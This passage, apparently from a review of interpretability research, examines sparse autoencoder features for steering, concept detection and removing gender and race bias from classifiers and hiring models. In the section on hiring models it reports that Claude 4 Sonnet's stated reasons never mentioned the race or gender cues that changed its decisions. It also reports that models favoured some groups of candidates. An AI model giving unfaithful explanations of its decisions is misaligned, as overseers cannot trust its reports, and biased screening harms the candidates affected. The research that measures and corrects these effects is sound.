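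Mueller and colleagues first looked for the single feature that best tracked each concept. The probes tracked the concepts substantially better than any SAE's features until the correlation between science and positive sentiment reached 0.9. Most SAE features nevertheless responded to only one concept (high DCI Disentanglement), and a simple predictor could recover every concept from the features. But every SAE had low *completeness*, which measures how fully a single feature captures a concept. A predictor generally needed about ten features before its accuracy levelled off.

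The team then *steered* the models. For each value of each concept, they took the feature that correlated with it most and set it to five times its highest value in the training data. They left the part of the activations that the SAE had failed to reconstruct unchanged, so that any effect came from the feature. Probes on the final layer measured how far each concept's log-odds moved. If $\Delta_{ij}$ is the effect on concept value $j$ of steering the feature for value $i$, then

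$$\text{selectivity}_i = \frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_j |\Delta_{ij}|},$$

where the sum covers the values of the other three concepts. A score of 1 means that the unintended changes add up to as much as the intended one. *Independence* is the corresponding ratio for a concept, comparing the effect of its own feature with the effects of the other concepts' features on it. The table gives the averages.

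| SAE | Correlation in training | Pythia-70M, independence | Pythia-70M, selectivity | Gemma-2-2B, independence | Gemma-2-2B, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

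Every average selectivity is below 1. At a selectivity of 0.29, the unintended changes add up to about 3.4 times the intended one. They are spread over the seven to nine values of the other concepts, so the average unintended change is 38–49% as large as the intended one. Some features did much better, and the highest selectivity was 1.29. Stronger correlation in the training sentences didn't consistently make steering less selective.

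Choosing the wrong features does not explain the result. A feature that detects a concept in the input may not be the one that controls it in the output, and Mueller and colleagues cite earlier work that found these two sets of features to be almost entirely different. They therefore repeated the experiment with the features that had the largest estimated effect on the probes. The effects grew, but selectivity fell slightly.

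They also steered two features at once and compared the effect with the sum of the two separate effects. The match was almost perfect, with an $R^2$ between 0.98 and 1.00. They take this to mean that the features act on separate parts of the activations, although each one affects several concepts. But effects can add up without any such separation. Suppose steering adds $a\,d_1$ and $b\,d_2$ to the activations, and a concept's log-odds depend on them through a weighted sum with weights $w$. The combined effect is

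$$w\cdot(a\,d_1 + b\,d_2) = a\,(w\cdot d_1) + b\,(w\cdot d_2),$$

which is the sum of the separate effects even if $d_1$ and $d_2$ point the same way. The sparse shift autoencoders were trained on the final layer, which the linear probes also read, so their effects should add up automatically. The high $R^2$ therefore mostly shows that the network responds almost linearly to these changes.

The study is strong evidence that a high disentanglement score doesn't guarantee that features can be controlled separately, which matters to anyone who wants to delete a gender feature without changing anything else. It provides less evidence on whether SAEs help, because the steering results include no neurons or probe directions for comparison. The sentences were also much simpler than ordinary text, and setting a feature to five times its highest value is extreme.

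### Sparse features against simple baselines

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE features help detect concepts under difficult conditions. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or ungrammatical sentences, and used the activations of Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared this method with five standard classifiers that used the activations directly.

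Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether a practitioner who picks the method that does best on separate validation data would gain anything from also having SAE features. They did not pick methods on the test data because that would favour whichever side had more methods. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked the SAE for 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse overall than without SAE features. SAE features also brought no average gain when training examples were scarce or when one class was rare. Validation data would mislead if labels were wrong or the kind of text changed, so for those cases the team compared an SAE classifier directly with logistic regression. The SAE again had no advantage.

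A convincing feature can mislead. One feature detected whether an English text contained the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations of the texts, its AUC fell to 0.64 because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate this limitation.

Automatic descriptions also caused problems in other tasks. A language model had described one feature as responding to "names of researchers and scientific authors", but the feature identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989. The best feature for recognising headlines from the Obama years responded to strings of numbers.

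SAEs looked more useful for finding faults in data. In a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, one feature conflicted with many of the labels, and those sentences often turned out to be ungrammatical. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, the majority vote of three language models contradicted 25% of the labels. In another data set, which mixed human and machine-written texts, the best feature responded to full stops, and the machine-written texts did end in full stops more often. But ordinary logistic regression also led to both discoveries. The SAE's grammar feature was still considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the sentences with disputed labels.

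The choice of baseline also explains some of the earlier success of SAEs. When Kantamneni and colleagues combined SAE features from every token in a text but gave the baselines only the last token, the SAE beat the baselines on 19.6% of data sets. After they let the baselines combine tokens too, the figure fell to 8.7%. They accept that detecting concepts is only one possible use of SAEs, and that even a perfect set of features might not help much with detection.

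### Results from 2026

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) repeats the comparison on artificial activations whose true features are known. Supervised probes reached an average F1 score (a measure of detection accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. So noisy labels in real text don't explain the gap. However, the probes had labels for every feature, and SAEs are meant for cases where labels are unavailable.

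Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs find the right features, using artificial activations with 100 entries each, generated from 3,200 known features, of which about 20 were active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, four kinds of SAE each explained 71% of the variance. Yet three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all common, while the Top-K SAE recovered 43%. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an SAE has found the right features. Rare features, which might include those that matter for a small minority of people, are the most likely to be missing.

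One study compared ordinary SAEs with partly random ones on real language models, where nobody knows the true features. In the main comparison, each feature's direction in the partly random SAEs had to stay close to its random starting direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. To measure interpretability, one language model described each feature from examples, and another used the description to predict which texts would activate it. The predictions were right 88% of the time for one partly random SAE and 90% for the ordinary version. When a single feature was used to detect a concept, the partly random SAE scored 0.69 and the ordinary one 0.72.

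The restricted SAE even scored slightly higher (0.73 to 0.72) on the RAVEL test, which measures whether someone can change one fact in a model without changing others. After a successful edit, the model might place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language Parisians speak.

These features were not fully random, because the restricted SAE had plenty of room to learn. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a useful direction perpendicular to that starting point, whereas two random directions among 2,304 activations typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the RAVEL score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Ordinary SAEs therefore do learn something, but random directions would also achieve much of their usual scores. Korznikov and colleagues likewise present their results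 as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict against SAEs.

Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a supervised probe when the concept is known, and comparing any SAE with directly computed directions when the aim is to control a model's output. They discuss a benchmark that tests whether researchers can make a model answer in a chosen language. A direction computed from the difference between average activations scored 84.5 on it, and the same approach with SAE features scored 42.3, although the two methods also acted on different layers. They find SAEs more compelling for discovery, when researchers don't yet know which concepts to look for or want one set of features for many questions.

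Korznikov and colleagues used language models to judge interpretability. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used crowdworkers, who rated SAE features as significantly more interpretable than neurons. This supports the original hope, but a rating doesn't show that someone could predict what the model will do. Neurons are also a weak baseline, because nobody has to interpret a network one neuron at a time.

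### Removing gender features from a classifier

Marks and colleagues also used SAE features to remove a bias. They trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses, using Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labeled by profession and gender. Every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could fit the labels by learning either profession or gender. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

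Their method, SHIFT, first estimates how much each SAE feature contributes to the classifier's decisions, which identified 67 important features. The researchers then read the texts that activated each feature most strongly, looked at which words it made more likely, and judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession. Many of these promoted words associated with women. The researchers set the 55 features to zero and, in a second version, also retrained the classifier on the original biased data.

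The table gives accuracy on the test set. "Gender" is how often the predictions match the person's gender, whatever their profession, so the ideal is 50%. The last column gives the share of women the classifier labels as nurses minus the share of men it labels as nurses. Because the four groups are equally large, this gap is $2g - 1$, where $g$ is the gender figure.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst of the four groups | Gap in points |
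|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 74.8 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% | 20.2 |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 8.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 4.0 |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% | 46.4 |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% | 8.6 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | −1.2 |

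SHIFT is one of the clearest practical successes for separated features. With retraining, it used no biographies of male nurses or female professors but almost matched a classifier trained on balanced data. The researchers also planned to apply SHIFT to neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

The two rows with gender labels come close to testing the effect of arrangement, since both methods remove 55 units from the same network, chosen by their effect on gender predictions. Removing features worked far better than removing neurons. The comparison isn't exact, because each point in the network had 64 times as many features as neurons, and the researchers set the neurons to their average values rather than to zero. Information about gender is also probably spread over many neurons, so removing 55 of them is a poor way to remove it.

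Marks and colleagues stress that SHIFT can work even if nobody knows the unwanted signal in advance. But in this experiment, the people judging the features knew that the unwanted signal was gender. A harder test would use judges who had not been told what was wrong with the classifier.

Two later papers use the same task. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) replaces the general SAE with one specialised in a narrower subject, which captures rarer concepts. With this SAE, SHIFT's accuracy for the worst group rose from 76.0% to 88.5% without retraining. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) uses a faster method to find the important features and selects fewer of them. It matches or slightly exceeds SHIFT's accuracy on professions and keeps the gender figure near 50%. These results make it less likely that the first success depended on a particular SAE, but both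 come from the same data set.

### Race and gender directions in hiring models

SHIFT was not compared with the simplest alternative, which is to find the direction that represents gender in the original activations and remove it. The biased training set can't supply this direction, because gender and profession are identical there. But other texts can, and Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, later took this approach to hiring. (Samuel Marks worked on both studies.)

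In one study, researchers gave language models real résumés for information technology jobs and asked whether to interview each candidate. The same résumé appeared with names and pronouns that suggested a Black or white, male or female candidate. With a simple prompt that warned against discrimination, four open models treated the groups almost equally, with gaps below two percentage points. Adding the name, location and culture of a real company brought the bias back. Mistral Small 24B then chose Black candidates 11 percentage points more often than white ones. Whenever a bias appeared, in these models or in commercial ones, it favoured Black and female candidates.

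The models' explanations did not reveal their bias. The researchers examined 63 résumés for which the decision of Claude 4 Sonnet, a commercial model, changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and none of the model's explanations mentioned either.

To remove the bias, Karvonen and Marks used a separate set of short, artificial decision scenarios with labels for race and gender. For each attribute and layer, they took the difference between the two groups' average activations, divided each entry by its standard deviation, and scaled the result to a direction $u$ of length 1. They then changed the activations $v$ for every token to

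$$v' = v - (v\cdot u - b)\,u,$$

where $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along $u$. If those averages are 1 and 3, for example, every token moves to 2 along this direction and stays where it was along all perpendicular ones.

After this change, the gaps were typically under one point and always under 2.5. The change also worked when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni network at a historically Black college or a mostly white one, although the direction came from scenarios with explicit clues. The table shows some of the side effects. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the last two columns give the share of candidates the model would interview in one of the realistic settings.

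| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interviewed before | Interviewed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of bias. This explanation is hard to accept for Gemma-3 12B, whose rate rose by 13.5 points. If two groups were equally large, closing a 12-point gap by raising the lower group's rate would lift the average by only six points. The edit evidently also changed the model's general standard for candidates, and without a record of who was qualified, nobody can tell whether its decisions got better or worse.

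### Whether a labelled direction is enough

The hiring study shows that, for a known attribute with suitable labels, a direction in an entangled representation can be enough to remove most of a measured bias. In the rotated code $(u_1, u_2)$ for the discs, deleting either latent leaves some information about size. But the average codes of large and small discs differ along the direction $(1, -1)$, and removing that direction removes size completely while leaving brightness intact. Someone with labels can therefore find the right direction without first giving every other property its own latent. FFVAE also needs labels for the sensitive attribute, so it has no advantage in this respect.

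However, the result depends on where the labelled examples come from. In the earlier example, the discs' size and brightness have a correlation of 0.8, so bright discs are also larger on average. With brightness as the sensitive attribute, the difference between the averages for bright and dim discs is therefore 0.8 in size for every 1 in brightness. Removing that direction leaves only $z_1 - 0.8\,z_2$, which is, up to scale, the latent that satisfied demographic parity earlier and kept 36% of the variance in size. If the labelled examples instead come from discs whose size and brightness are independent, the difference lies along brightness alone, and removing it preserves size.

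Karvonen and Marks took their directions from artificial scenarios designed to isolate race and gender, which is closer to the second case. They tested the models on identical résumés, so qualifications could not differ between groups. The study therefore shows that a candidate's apparent race or gender had much less influence on the decision, but it doesn't test what happens to demographic parity or equalised odds when qualifications and group membership are correlated. It covers only two racial groups and two genders, and each further attribute would need its own labels.

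Karvonen and Marks also did not report removing SAE features from the same hiring models, so we can't tell from this study which method would leave less bias or do less damage. The case for SAEs is stronger when nobody has labelled the attribute or thought to look for it. Karvonen and Marks explored this use in an appendix, checking whether SAE features related to race and gender could reveal which models would become biased in realistic settings. They saw a suggestive correlation, but they had few models and many ways to run the analysis. When they tried to predict which warnings against discrimination would fail, the results were inconsistent.
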